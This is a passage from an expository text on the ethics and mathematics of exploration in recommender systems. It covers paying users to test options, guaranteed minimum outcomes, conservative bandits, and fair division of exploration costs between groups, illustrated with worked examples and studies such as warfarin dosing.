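Exploration hurt most when some options were very bad and the firms started with little data. When nine options were equally good and one was better, tests did little harm and the exploring firm won from the start. A new service whose failed tests do serious harm therefore has the strongest competitive reason not to explore.

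A head start also makes exploration safer. In the setting with many very good and very bad options, one firm served 200 users before the other entered. A greedy newcomer won 30 percent of the market from a greedy incumbent but only 12 percent from one using Thompson sampling. Exploring was the incumbent's best strategy regardless of what the newcomer did, while the newcomer did best by being greedy. Users were better off than when both firms started together, but the incumbent's data made it harder for other firms to enter.

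Removing competition doesn't guarantee exploration either. A monopolist that cares only about market share gains nothing from a better algorithm, because its users have nowhere else to go. One that cares about its users' welfare should explore well, and it can learn faster than two firms that split the data.

These models leave out prices, and the firms can't change their algorithms in response to each other. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019), which presents the simulations, also warns that a firm's average reputation can be a poor predictor of whether it will win. A few very successful runs can raise an exploring firm's average even when it trails its rival in most runs.

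### Whether payment exploits poorer users

If a platform pays users to try untested options, poorer users may do most of the trials. Han and colleagues assume that users value money differently, partly because some are richer. They show that if the platform knows how much each user values money, its cheapest policy is to pay only those who value it above some threshold.

Suppose half the users in the running example value money twice as much as the others. When A is worth 0.8, these users will try B for 0.2, while the rest want 0.4. A platform that can tell the two groups apart will pay 0.2 and get all its explorers from the first group, but a platform that can't will get the same explorers if it offers everyone 0.2. Han and colleagues also prove that better information about how users value money never reduces the value a platform can guarantee. This gives the platform a reason to estimate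 users' finances from their searches and purchases.

One argument for paying users is that refusing to pay doesn't protect poorer users if the platform then persuades them to explore for nothing. Someone who knows the odds and accepts 0.2 considers the exchange fair, and withdrawing the offer removes a choice they wanted. This argument is convincing only if users know what they are giving up, so it doesn't justify the offer of 0.1 with hidden results, which users accept because they don't know that A is worth 0.8.

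A better policy would base the payment on the expected loss rather than on the least that someone will accept. Everyone who tries B would then get 0.4, and those who value money more would come out ahead. In the example, this costs 0.2 more per trial, a small amount compared with the later users' gain of 7.84. Poorer users might still volunteer more often, but they would no longer be paid less for the same risk.

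Even this payment may be inadequate when a bad result is hard to recover from. A payment that covers the average delay does little for a user who can't afford to miss a day's work. A refund that covers the actual loss works better for delays and bad meals, but any refund may be inadequate for a patient harmed by an untested drug.

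## Guaranteeing every user a minimum outcome

A recommender can pay users for losses it has caused, or it can limit in advance how bad its recommendations may be. Bahar and colleagues ask whether a system can explore while acting as a *fiduciary*, a legal term for someone, such as a trustee, who must use everything they know in their client's interest. They object to the incentive-compatible policies described earlier because these sometimes send a user to an option that the recommender expects to be worse than the default, which is what the user would choose without a recommendation. A user who found this out might well stop trusting the recommender.

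### Three guarantees, from strict to loose

Bahar and colleagues compare three guarantees. All of them use the recommender's estimates, including everything it has learned from earlier users.

- The *delegate rule* requires the recommender to choose whatever the user would choose if they had the same data. Only a greedy recommender satisfies it.
- The *option floor* (in the paper, ex-post individual rationality) forbids recommending any option with a lower expected value than the default.
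- The *lottery floor* (ex-ante individual rationality) lets the recommender pick an option at random, provided that the average over the whole lottery is at least as high as the default's value.

Their example has three options. The default is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, the second option any from 0 to 20, and the third any from 0 to 10, so their averages are 15, 10 and 5. The first user takes the default. If it turns out to be worth more than 10, all three guarantees rule out any exploration, because no mixture of the other two options averages more than 10.

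If the default is worth only 4, the recommender can try the second option under any of the guarantees. Suppose that option turns out to be worth 7. The delegate rule then stops exploration, because 7 is more than the third option's average of 5. The option floor still lets the recommender test the third option, because it compares that average with the default's 4, not with the 7 already found.

The two floors differ when the default is worth 8. The option floor allows the second option but never the third. The lottery floor allows the third option with probability *p*, beside the second, if

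5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) ≥ 8,

which means that *p* can be at most 0.4.

The lottery helps because the order of testing matters. If the recommender tries the second option first, it can go on to the third only if the second turns out to be worth more than 8, which has a probability of 57 percent. With the lottery, it tries the third option first 40 percent of the time, and it can still try the second afterward because the second's average remains 10. This raises the probability that it can test both from 57 to 74 percent.

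However, the lottery floor protects users only before the draw. A user who draws the third option has an expected value of 5 when the default would have given 8, and the recommender has this information when it makes the recommendation. The floor also gives little protection if the recommender doesn't draw at random, or if it runs the risky lotteries mainly on users who are unlikely to complain.

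### Whose knowledge the guarantee uses

In the running example, where the default is A, the three guarantees have the same effect. When A is worth 0.8, they all forbid B, because B averages 0.4 and there is no better option to balance it in a lottery. When A is worth 0.2, they all allow B. Users therefore get the same results as under full disclosure, with an average regret of 4.22 for a hundred users. The best incentive-compatible policy, which sends the second user to B half the time when A is worth 0.8, has an average regret of 0.52.

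That policy also gives the second user at least as much on average as A would, but incentive compatibility calculates this average from what the user knows, while the floors use what the recommender knows, which is that A is worth exactly 0.8. A user who hears only "B" has no reason to prefer A, so keeping A's result secret can make B acceptable to the user, but it doesn't change whether a floor allows B.

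A guaranteed minimum doesn't ensure that users follow the advice, so Bahar and colleagues add a version of their method that is also incentive-compatible. Like Mansour and colleagues, they divide users into groups and test on one random member of each. The other members get the default until some option has beaten it. In the three-option example with a default worth 8, most of the group gets 8 even though the second option has an expected value of 10. The method withholds the second option because it is needed to balance the third in a lottery. These users get the promised minimum, but a trustee who kept quiet about a better investment for this reason would be failing in their duty.

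### Exploring without breaking the floor

Bahar and colleagues' algorithm for the lottery floor has three phases. In primary exploration, it tests options through lotteries among those nobody has tried. If one beats the default, the algorithm moves to secondary exploration, where it balances each remaining option against the best one found so far. In the final phase, it gives everyone the best option it has found.

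In one example, four options have average values of 20, 15, 10 and 5, but their actual values are 6, 3, 7 and 2. The recommender knows the averages but not the actual values.

| User | Lottery | Option drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Default | 6 |
| Second | Second option 10%, fourth 90% | Second | 3 |
| Third | Third option 20%, fourth 80% | Third | 7 |
| Fourth onward, until the fourth option comes up | Third option 50%, fourth 50% | Third, then eventually fourth | 7, then 2 |
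| Everyone after that | None | Third | 7 |

Each lottery averages exactly 6, the value of the default, so users gain nothing on average by following the recommender during exploration. The recommender uses its whole advantage to learn. With *K* options and a highest possible value of *H*, exploration takes at most *K*(*H* + 1) users on average, or 164 here.

The hard part of primary exploration is choosing the lotteries, because one unlucky draw can use up a promising option needed to balance a risky one. Bahar and colleagues prove that lotteries between two options are enough, and find the best ones by working backward from every situation where exploration could end. The number of situations doubles with each added option, so 20 options give more than a million combinations of untested options alone.

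*Near-Linear MIR Algorithms for Stochastically-Ordered Priors* (2025) gives a much faster method for a common special case. It assumes that the options can be ranked so that a higher-ranked one is always at least as likely to exceed any given value. This holds when results are either good or bad, and when they follow bell curves of equal width. The recommender then pairs any untested option that looks better than the default with the most promising of those that look worse. The proof relies on the fact that the chance of getting through all the options in primary exploration is the same whichever pairs the recommender uses. The computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of options, so a floor of this kind is now practical to compute for a long list.

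### What the guarantees cost later users

Bahar and colleagues also construct cases in which the guarantees greatly reduce what users get. Suppose the default is always worth 1, and each of nine other options is worth 10 with a probability of just under 10 percent and otherwise nothing. Each of the nine averages slightly less than 1, so the lottery floor rules them all out and everyone gets 1 forever. A recommender without a floor would test all nine and find a good one 61 percent of the time, which would give later users 6.5 on average. With a hundred options and a highest value of 100, later users would average about 63 without the floor instead of 1 with it.

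The table uses three such constructions, each with ten options and a highest value of 10. It shows what later users get on average once exploration has ended.

| Stricter rule | Looser rule | Average under the stricter rule | Average under the looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate rule | Option floor | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Option floor | Lottery floor | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lottery floor | No guarantee | 1.0 | 6.5 |

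In the middle row, the default is usually worth 1, a second option is always worth 2, and eight risky options average just under 1. The option floor forbids the risky options when the default is worth 1. The lottery floor allows them because the recommender can balance them against the second option's certain value of 2.

In ordinary cases, the floor lowers the average outcome much less. Suppose every option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to *H*, and the default is very slightly better on average. Half the time the default is worth more than *H*/2, so the floor prevents exploration and users get about 3*H*/4. The other half of the time the recommender may test everything, and with many options it finds one worth nearly *H*. The overall average is about 7*H*/8, compared with nearly *H* without a floor. The average without a floor is therefore at most 8/7 times the average with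 one, or 16/15 times with only two options. In the running example, later users get 0.66 with a floor and 0.70 without one, a ratio of about 1.06.

A guaranteed minimum sacrifices the most potential benefit when the default is reliable and most alternatives fail but a few succeed greatly. Drug development is often like this, and it is also where the case for protecting each patient is strongest.

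### Limiting the total loss

A company may be more concerned about its total results than about any single user. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a business that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. If the default is worth μ₀ on average and the permitted loss is α, the options used for the first *t* users must have a total expected value of at least

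(1 − α)μ₀*t*,

and this must hold for every *t*.

Each use of the default adds αμ₀ to an allowance for later tests. In the running example, suppose A is worth 0.8 and the permitted loss is 10 percent. The recommender must then average at least 0.72 per user, and each user who takes A adds 0.08 to the allowance. Because B could be worthless, the allowance must reach 0.72 before anyone tries it. Nine users of A provide that much, so the tenth user can try B. If the permitted loss is only 1 percent, the hundredth user is the first who can try B.

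The simplest plan is to use only the default until the allowance covers the total loss that learning might cause. Wu and colleagues show that it is better to start testing as soon as the allowance permits and return to the default whenever it runs low. Suppose a default worth 0.5 has one alternative, the permitted loss is 10 percent, and there are a million users. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is about 20,000 under the simple plan and about 1,020 under the better one, of which 20 comes from the floor. They prove that in the worst case no method can do much better.

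This kind of floor protects the company's total revenue, but the tenth user still loses 0.4 on average by trying B. The good results of the previous nine users don't reduce that loss.

Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, apply the limit to every round separately, so that a recommender never makes a suggestion that a user would strongly dislike. Their method starts from the default and changes it slightly in a random direction. They prove that the regret added by the limit grows more slowly than the regret from learning. The method needs options that can vary continuously, such as the amounts of ingredients in a recipe, so it doesn't work for films, which can't be blended.

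A lottery can serve the same purpose when options can't be divided. If A is worth 0.8, a lottery that picks B with probability *p* stays within 10 percent of the default on average when 0.4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.72, so *p* can be at most 0.2. The table compares the rules for a hundred users when A is worth 0.8.

| Rule | Who tries B | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three guarantees in Bahar and colleagues | Nobody | 8.0 |
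| Total within 1 percent of the default's | The hundredth user | 8.4 |
| Total within 10 percent of the default's | The tenth user | 1.2 |
| Each user's lottery within 10 percent of the default | Each user from the second on has a 20 percent chance, until one does | 0.9 |
| Best incentive-compatible policy | The second or third user | 0.6 |

Allowing a shortfall of 10 percent removes most of the disadvantage of a floor. Allowing 1 percent is worse than allowing none, because the hundredth and last user takes the risk and nobody is left to benefit. A designer who wants a floor on total losses should therefore check that the allowance will permit a test while enough users remain to benefit from it.

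*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that under a percentage floor, a recommender can, in the worst case, lose a fixed share of the default's value on every user forever. A fixed cap on the total loss would prevent this, but when the recommender sees only the results of options people try, such a cap can make regret against the other options grow in proportion to the number of users. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a limit between these two, a cap that grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so a service with a million users gets roughly twice the allowance of one with a thousand.

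*SHPRR* (2026) counts actual results instead of expected ones. If A is worth 0.8, a failed test of B uses up 0.8 of the budget and a successful one adds 0.2 to it. This is easier to explain, but a run of bad luck can use up the budget even when B is good.

A system can also show users the default alongside an untested option. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that show two options and learn which one the user prefers. Its floor counts only the better of the two. When the allowance runs out, the system pairs the default with an untested option, so it keeps learning, which it couldn't do by comparing the default with itself. In the paper's simulations, the usual algorithms fell below the floor early on in nearly every setting, while the new ones kept to it with a moderate increase in regret. This approach suits search results, which people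 can compare before relying on either, but not driving routes, because a driver has to commit to one.

### People who come back often

Even a modest risk on each visit can add up for someone who uses a service every day. Mansour and colleagues' method gives every member of a group the same chance of being the explorer, so the same person may be unlucky several times. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Markets*, limit this for platforms such as Uber and Instagram. They call a visit unsatisfactory if the user followed the recommendation and got less than it cost them in time or money. Before testing an option on someone, the recommender checks whether

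(unsatisfactory visits + 1) / (all visits + 1) ≤ the user's tolerance.

If the condition fails, that person gets the best option known so far.

For example, suppose the tolerance is 20 percent. A new user can't be an explorer, because a single bad visit would make the share of bad visits 100 percent. After four good visits, the recommender can run one test. If it goes badly, the next test has to wait until the user has made nine visits in total. Protecting newcomers fits the finding by Ayiku and colleagues that users with short histories reach their limit for exploration sooner, although the evidence was weak.

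The rule counts bad visits without weighting them by severity, so five lost minutes count as much as a missed flight. It also allows more bad visits for people who use the service more. At a tolerance of 20 percent, someone with a thousand visits can have 200 bad ones. The platform also needs to know each user's tolerance, which few users have ever stated.

More seriously, Dai and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to 100 percent where users don't come back, which removes the protection altogether. A platform that serves both residents and tourists could then easily keep its regular customers happy by doing all its testing on the tourists. A rule against testing too much on any one person therefore needs a second limit that covers people who visit only once.

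### Early users against later ones

The main objection to all these floors is that they protect a few early users but leave many later ones worse off. When A is worth 0.8, a strict floor spares the second user an average loss of 0.4, but later users lose a total of 7.84 if there are a hundred users in all, and about 80 if there are a thousand. Users may not even want the floor. As calculated earlier, someone who doesn't know their place in the queue does better on average if the second user always tries B than under full disclosure, which here gives the same results as a strict floor. Everyone would therefore vote against the floor before learning their place.

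One reply is that these losses are of different kinds. Under the floor, later users get 0.8, the same as they would have had without the recommender, and miss an improvement that nobody has discovered yet. The second user, if sent to B, loses something they would otherwise have had. People who think it is worse to take something from one person than to fail to benefit others will accept a floor even when it lowers the total. People who care only about the total won't, and further calculation can't resolve this disagreement.

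Bahar and colleagues base their argument more on trust. They imagine a user asking why anyone should follow a system that sometimes gives advice expected to be harmful. Deb and colleagues argue that people who keep seeing two poor options have little reason to go on trusting the service. If enough users leave, exploration stops and later users lose too, so guaranteeing a minimum outcome could benefit everyone in the long run. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it on real users. In the Facebook Watch experiment, exploratory videos reduced engagement only slightly, but users may react much more strongly to a bad route or loan.

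A floor can support trust only if someone can check that the recommender meets it. Users can't, but an outside auditor could compare each recommendation with the estimates the recommender had at the time. This is simpler than checking incentive compatibility, which also requires knowing what users believed. Bahar and colleagues expect that authorities might impose such floors in some fields.

Professional duty is the strongest argument for a floor in the fields where it applies. A doctor or financial adviser has accepted responsibility for the person in front of them and can't excuse bad advice on the grounds that it will help others later. Bahar and colleagues accept that in banking and healthcare it may be impossible to relax even the delegate rule. *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on experimental design, describes trials for rare or fatal diseases in which the main aim is to give every participant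 the most effective treatment possible. For a rare disease, this does relatively little harm to later patients, because there are few of them. *Beyond ATE* also warns that concentrating on the treatments that look best leaves too little data on the others, so for a common disease the same duty could deprive many patients of a better drug.

A film site has made no comparable promise to its users, and a strict floor there would mostly protect them from films they don't enjoy. For such services, it seems more sensible to set a floor with some tolerance and limit how often the same person can get a poor recommendation.

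Payment can also reconcile the two sides, although Bahar and colleagues leave it out of their model. If money counts toward the user's outcome, the payment of 0.4 described earlier satisfies the floor. The floor then prevents only tests that the platform won't pay for and tests that cause harm money can't compensate for.

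## Dividing the cost of exploration between groups of users

Even when two groups share a recommender and have the same limit on each user's loss, one group may do far more of the exploring. One group's data can also change what the recommender suggests to the other, an effect Raghavan and colleagues call a *group externality*. The externality is negative if a group would have done better with a recommender of its own.

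### How a majority's data can misdirect a minority

Their example is about driving directions. All drivers are going to the same place and must cross one of two bridges. Of every 10,000 drivers, the majority, 9,500, can reach only the top bridge. Among the minority, the other 500, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can reach either.

The recommender uses LinUCB, a standard learning algorithm. Like the method that Liu and colleagues analyze, it adds a bonus to each option's average result. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of trips recorded for that option. Suppose a trip is worth 0.5 on the top bridge and 0.49 on the bottom bridge. With the smallest bonus that Raghavan and colleagues' theorem allows, after 10,000 drivers the bonus is about 0.06 for the top bridge and 0.27 for the bottom bridge. The recommender sends the 25 drivers over the bottom bridge because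 its bonus is larger by about 0.21, far more than the 0.01 difference in value.

If the minority had its own recommender, it would have 475 results for the bottom bridge and at most 25 for the top one, so the bonus would favor the top bridge.

| Better bridge | Minority has its own recommender | Minority shares with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The 25 drivers take the better bridge | The 25 drivers take the worse bridge |
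| Bottom | The 25 drivers take the worse bridge | The 25 drivers take the better bridge |

The majority's data harm the minority when the top bridge is better and help them when the bottom bridge is better. The harm comes from an algorithm that explores the less familiar bridge even though 475 people have to cross it anyway. The minority is not being sacrificed for the majority, whose drivers have no choice of bridge.

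Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm always does about as well as the better of the two arrangements. In their example, the difference between the bridges is 1 divided by the square root of the number of drivers, which is too small for any algorithm to detect reliably. If each trip is either good or bad, the better bridge would have the higher average after 10,000 trips only about two times in three. A larger population wouldn't help, because the difference shrinks as the population grows. If each bridge is equally likely to be better, the minority's expected regret therefore grows with the square root of the number of drivers under any algorithm. But in each version of the example, one of the two arrangements keeps that regret below a fixed limit.

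The losses are small, however. The 25 drivers lose at most 0.25 in total. Among a million drivers, 2,500 would have a choice and could lose 0.001 each, or 2.5 in total.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, object that the harm depends on a time horizon fixed in advance. If the difference between the bridges stays at 0.01 and drivers keep arriving, those without a choice supply more and more results for both bridges. The recommender eventually learns which is better with almost no need to test them on drivers who have a choice. A recommender for the minority alone would get no such results for the top bridge and would have to keep testing it on some of its drivers, so in the long run the majority's presence can only help the minority.

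They are right about the long run, but it may be a long way off. With the same bonus as before, LinUCB would keep recommending the worse bridge until more than seven million drivers had come, and by then about 19,000 minority drivers would have lost 0.01 each. A navigation app in a large city might reach that number of drivers within weeks, but a hospital would never see that many patients.

### Why the cheapest explorers are often the worst off

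A more lasting conflict arises when two groups could both test the same option and neither wants to. Suppose an untested option is worth 0.4 on average, like B in the running example. Group 1's best existing option is worth 0.5, and group 2's is worth 0.9. In each trial, a member of group 1 would give up 0.1 on average, and a member of group 2 would give up 0.5. Because results vary, the recommender needs 100 trials, and a trial by either group is equally informative.

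The trials add 10 to total regret if group 1 does them all, and 50 if group 2 does. A recommender that minimizes total regret therefore explores only on group 1, which already had the worse options.

Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally when each group has a fixed set of options. Under any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret, the group whose best option is worse than every other group's loses as much to exploration as it would with its own recommender. Groups with better options use its results without sharing that loss.

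One group can end up doing nearly all the exploring without anyone intending it. Baek and Farias simulated two groups that share an option worth 0. Group A also has an option worth 0.5, and group B has one worth 0.7. A standard optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the shared option's estimated value, and the bonus grows slowly while nobody tries the option. Once the total passes 0.5, the algorithm has someone in group A test the option, and the new result lowers the bonus again. The total rarely reaches 0.7, so group B did almost no exploring after about the first 200 of 3,000 users.

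There is no conflict if the shared option is best for either group, because that group will use it anyway. One group can explore for another only if the results apply to both. If a drug affects women differently, trials on men can't replace trials on women, so women don't benefit from being left out. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* reports that women have more adverse drug reactions than men, but that few trials look for differences between the sexes. Vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women, which often leaves them and their infants without protection against dangerous infections. Under the international guidelines the paper describes, researchers should therefore distribute both burdens and benefits fairly, and justify leaving any group out.

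### Dividing the trials by bargaining

Baek and Farias propose dividing exploration as if the groups had negotiated over it. If they can't agree, each group uses its own recommender and pays for all its own exploration. A group's gain from cooperating is the amount it saves compared with that. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that only one way of dividing such gains meets four conditions:

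- No other division would make one group better off without making another worse off.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- Measuring one group's results on a different scale doesn't change the division.
- Ruling out divisions that the groups would not have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that maximizes the product of the gains. In the example, suppose that either group alone would also need 100 trials, and that group 1 does *x* of the shared ones. Group 1 saves 10 − 0.1*x*, and group 2 saves 50 − 0.5(100 − *x*), which is 0.5*x*. The product is

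(10 − 0.1*x*) × 0.5*x* = 0.05*x*(100 − *x*),

which is largest when *x* is 50. Each group does 50 trials, at a cost of 5 to group 1 and 25 to group 2. Both pay half of what they would have paid alone. Moving one more trial from group 1 to group 2 would increase group 1's saving by 2 percent and reduce group 2's by 2 percent, so neither has the stronger claim to a change.

If the groups explored separately, their total cost would be 60. The cheapest policy lowers it to 10, and bargaining lowers it to 30. Baek and Farias define the *price of fairness* as the share of the possible saving that the groups give up. Here, the groups give up 20 of a possible 50 under bargaining, so the price of fairness is 40 percent.

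The extra cost is much smaller in Baek and Farias's own model, where the number of trials a group needs depends on the difference it has to detect. Group 2's difference is five times as large as group 1's, so it needs only a twenty-fifth as many trials, or 4. Its cost of exploring alone would be 2 instead of 50. Bargaining then assigns 98 trials to group 1 and 2 to group 2, at a total cost of 10.8. The price of fairness is still 40 percent, but only because the possible saving is so small.

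Baek and Farias prove that the price of fairness is at most 50 percent when each option is available either to all groups or to only one. Without that condition, the guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows. If the maximum possible saving were the same for every group, four groups would keep at least 75 percent of the possible saving, but a hundred groups might keep only 19 percent. Such bad cases appear to be unusual. When Baek and Farias assigned options to groups at random, the median price of fairness was 7.3 percent with three groups and 1.5 percent with fifty. The median was higher, between 33 and 52 percent, when one group could use every option and each of the others had only two.

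Because of the condition about scales, the bargaining solution would still give each group 50 trials if the cost per trial for group 2 were 5 instead of 0.5, and the total cost would be 255. That is hard to accept if group 2 consists of frail patients who suffer more from a bad treatment. The method also takes the groups' unequal options as given. Baek and Farias regard that inequality as a separate problem, since it would remain even if the recommender already had full information.

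If money can make up for the losses, compensating group 1 is better than moving trials to group 2, which loses more from each trial. Group 1 could do all 100 trials and receive 25 from group 2. Group 2 would lose the same amount as under the bargaining split, and group 1 would end up 15 ahead instead of 5 behind. A platform could arrange this by charging group 2 slightly more and giving group 1 a discount.

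### Learning the right dose of warfarin

Baek and Farias tested their method on records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another, and the wrong dose can cause severe harm. The patients' doctors had found the right doses by trial and error. From these records, Baek and Farias built a model of which patients need a low, medium or high dose, then calculated how much regret each group would incur while a recommender learned this.

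The table gives regret divided by the logarithm of the number of patients, so only the relative sizes matter. The records cover three racial groups, which Baek and Farias label A, B and C.

| Group | Regret alone | Regret under the cheapest policy | Regret under bargaining | Saving under the cheapest policy | Saving under bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
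| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 | 69.2 | 49.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 100.4 | 99.6 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
| 70 or over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 | 68.0 | 64.1 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, race C bears 90 percent of the regret, and sharing reduces its regret only a little. Bargaining more than triples that reduction, while the total reduction across all groups shrinks by only 0.8 percent. When patients are grouped by age, bargaining has a smaller effect but shrinks the total reduction by about 6 percent.

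Bargaining doesn't equalize the burden, though. Race C still bears 68 percent of the regret, and race A bears none. Race B's regret more than quadruples, although it is still a third of what the group would bear alone. The results are also calculated from old records, and no patient was dosed by either method. The study counts every wrong dose as equally bad, but an overdose that causes bleeding may be much worse than a dose that is slightly too low.

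### Other ways to divide the trials

Bargaining is one of several defensible rules. The table applies them to the example of 100 trials, again assuming that each group alone would need 100.

| Rule | Trials by group 1 | Trials by group 2 | Cost to group 1 | Cost to group 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total cost | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal cost | 83 | 17 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
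| Bargaining | 50 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Random selection, groups of equal size | 50 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Protect the group that saves least | 17 | 83 | 1.7 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| Protect the group with the worse overall results | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Equal cost is the easiest rule to explain, and the total cost is fairly low here, but the rule ignores what each group gains. Compared with exploring alone, group 1 still bears 83 percent of its cost, and group 2 bears only 17 percent.

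A rule that protects the worst-off group divides the trials differently depending on how the designer measures a group's position. If the worst-off group is the one that loses most from exploration, the rule gives the same result as dividing the cost equally. If it is the one that saves least by sharing, group 2 does most of the trials. If it is the one with the worse results overall, group 2 does all of them, because its members get about 0.9 and group 1's get about 0.5.

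Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, minimize the largest loss that any group suffers from exploration. Their algorithm keeps a list of options that might still be best for some group and spreads the tests over everyone who can use them. It also limits each group's estimated loss, so a group does less testing if the listed options are much worse than what it already has. If a hundred groups share all their options, the worst-off group's loss falls to about a tenth of what it could be if that group explored alone. Sharing data doesn't help groups that have no options in common. Unlike Baek and Farias's results, which apply only in the long run, these also apply to a limited number of users.

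Random selection is practical because the company doesn't need to know anyone's race, age or income. It divides the trials roughly in proportion to group size. If group 1 made up 90 percent of users, it would do about 90 trials at a cost of 9, and group 2 would do about 10 at a cost of 5. Each user has the same chance of being picked, but those picked from group 2 still lose five times as much as those picked from group 1.

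### Early users as a group

The order in which people arrive also creates groups, since early users explore and later ones benefit. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, judge a policy by a kind of average that can give extra weight to whoever does worst. If *m*ₜ is the expected result of user *t*, out of *T* users, the average is

((*m*₁^*p* + … + *m*ₜ^*p* + … + *m*_T^*p*) / *T*)^(1/*p*).

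When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which Nash's solution also maximizes when applied to gains. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, only the worst result counts.

In the running example with a hundred users, suppose A has proved to be worth 0.8. If nobody tries B, everyone gets 0.8. If the second user tries it, that user gets 0.4 on average and each later user gets 0.88.

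| Value of *p* | Nobody tries B | The second user tries B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.874 |
| Close to 0 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| −1 | 0.800 | 0.869 |
| −5 | 0.800 | 0.810 |
| −6 | 0.800 | 0.776 |
| Minus infinity | 0.800 | 0.400 |

The trial is worthwhile for any *p* down to −5, so a designer can give early users considerable extra weight and still explore.

Sarkar and colleagues prove that greater strictness (a lower *p*) makes the average shortfall grow faster with the number of options when *p* is below −1. Between 0 and −1, lowering *p* changes that growth by no more than logarithmic factors. With ten options and *p* at −3, the shortfall is about ten times as large as under the ordinary average, ignoring constants, and the service would need a hundred times as many users to make up the difference.

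No algorithm can avoid this loss. If only one of ten options is any good and nobody knows which, the first user has a one-in-ten chance of getting it, and a strict average heavily penalizes such a low expectation. The best an algorithm can do is find something decent quickly. Sarkar and colleagues' method tries some options much more often than others, in a random order, until one has clearly shown some value. From then on, it balances each risky test with a use of that option. The method assumes that no option is harmful on average, so in medicine somebody must already have screened the treatments for safety.

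### When equal chances lead to unequal results

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of being the explorer, but the results are unequal. In the example of 100 trials, suppose a coin toss decides which group does all of them. The average cost is 5 for group 1 and 25 for group 2, the same as under the bargaining split. But the actual cost is either 10 for group 1 and nothing for group 2, or 50 for group 2 and nothing for group 1. Splitting the trials has the same average cost without the risk that group 2 bears a cost of 50, so tossing a coin for whole groups makes sense only when the trials can't be split.

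Even a fair draw among individuals may give them unequal prospects. Suppose A is worth 0.8, and the recommender picks one of the second to eleventh users at random to try B. Each has a 10 percent chance of an average loss of 0.4. The eleventh user also has a 90 percent chance of benefiting from someone else's trial, but no one in the draw can try B before the second user. The second user therefore expects to lose 0.04, the seventh to break even, and the eleventh to gain 0.032. The draw also delays the trial by 4.5 users on average, which reduces later users' expected gain from 7.84 to 7.48.

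In *Envious Explore and Exploit*, Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025) tested whether luck evens out for people who use a service repeatedly. In their model, the options change daily but stay the same within each day, like a restaurant's daily special. Their main example has two people who eat out every day and two restaurants. Each special is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The first person to go tries the first restaurant. If that meal is worth at least 0.5, the second person goes there too, and otherwise tries the second restaurant. The first person gets 0.5 on average and the second gets 0.625.

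If the order is random each day, both people have the same expected total, but the typical gap between their actual totals grows with the square root of the number of days. The gap's standard deviation is 5 after 300 days and 10 after 1,200. Ben-Porat and colleagues call this gap *envy* and prove that it grows this way for almost any algorithm that ignores who the users are.

How serious this is depends on whether one measures the total gap, which grows over time, or the gap per meal, which shrinks. After 300 days, each person has collected about 169 on average, so a gap of 5 is roughly 3 percent of that. After 30,000 days, the gap would be about 0.3 percent. It is much worse for the same person to go first every day, as commuters who always leave before the rush hour do, because the expected gap then grows by 0.125 a day and reaches 37.5 after 300 days.

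A platform can do better than chance by keeping track of who has done well. Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest using notifications to encourage people with the highest totals to go first next time. Even if the notifications sometimes fail, the expected gap stays below a fixed limit however long the service runs, as long as the person who is ahead is more likely to go first. If the notifications work three times in four, the limit they prove for the two diners is about 70, which is too high to be of much use. They suspect the true gap is much smaller.

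They also designed an algorithm that never lets the gap exceed 1. Without using the first diner's experience, the two people would get a total of 1 per day. The best algorithm raises this to 1.125, and the capped one raises it to at least 1.0625, keeping at least half the benefit. But the capped algorithm limits the gap partly by making one person worse off without helping the other. When the first meal is bad and a better one might widen the gap too far, it sends the second person to the same bad meal. Changing the order is a better remedy because it shares the benefit of exploration without reducing it.

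Equal chances are therefore a reasonable standard for small, frequent losses, especially if the platform also corrects long runs of bad luck. They are weaker protection against a rare, serious loss. A patient harmed by an experimental drug is not helped by having had the same odds as everyone else, and there may be no later rounds to make up for the harm.

### Whom companies have chosen

Companies often test on whole countries or classes of customer. From October 19, 2017, Facebook moved posts by news outlets, charities, political parties and other pages out of the main News Feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. Users had to open a separate Explore Feed to see them. Mosseri, then head of News Feed, explained in *Ending the Explore Feed Test* (2018) that people had been asking to see more from friends and family.

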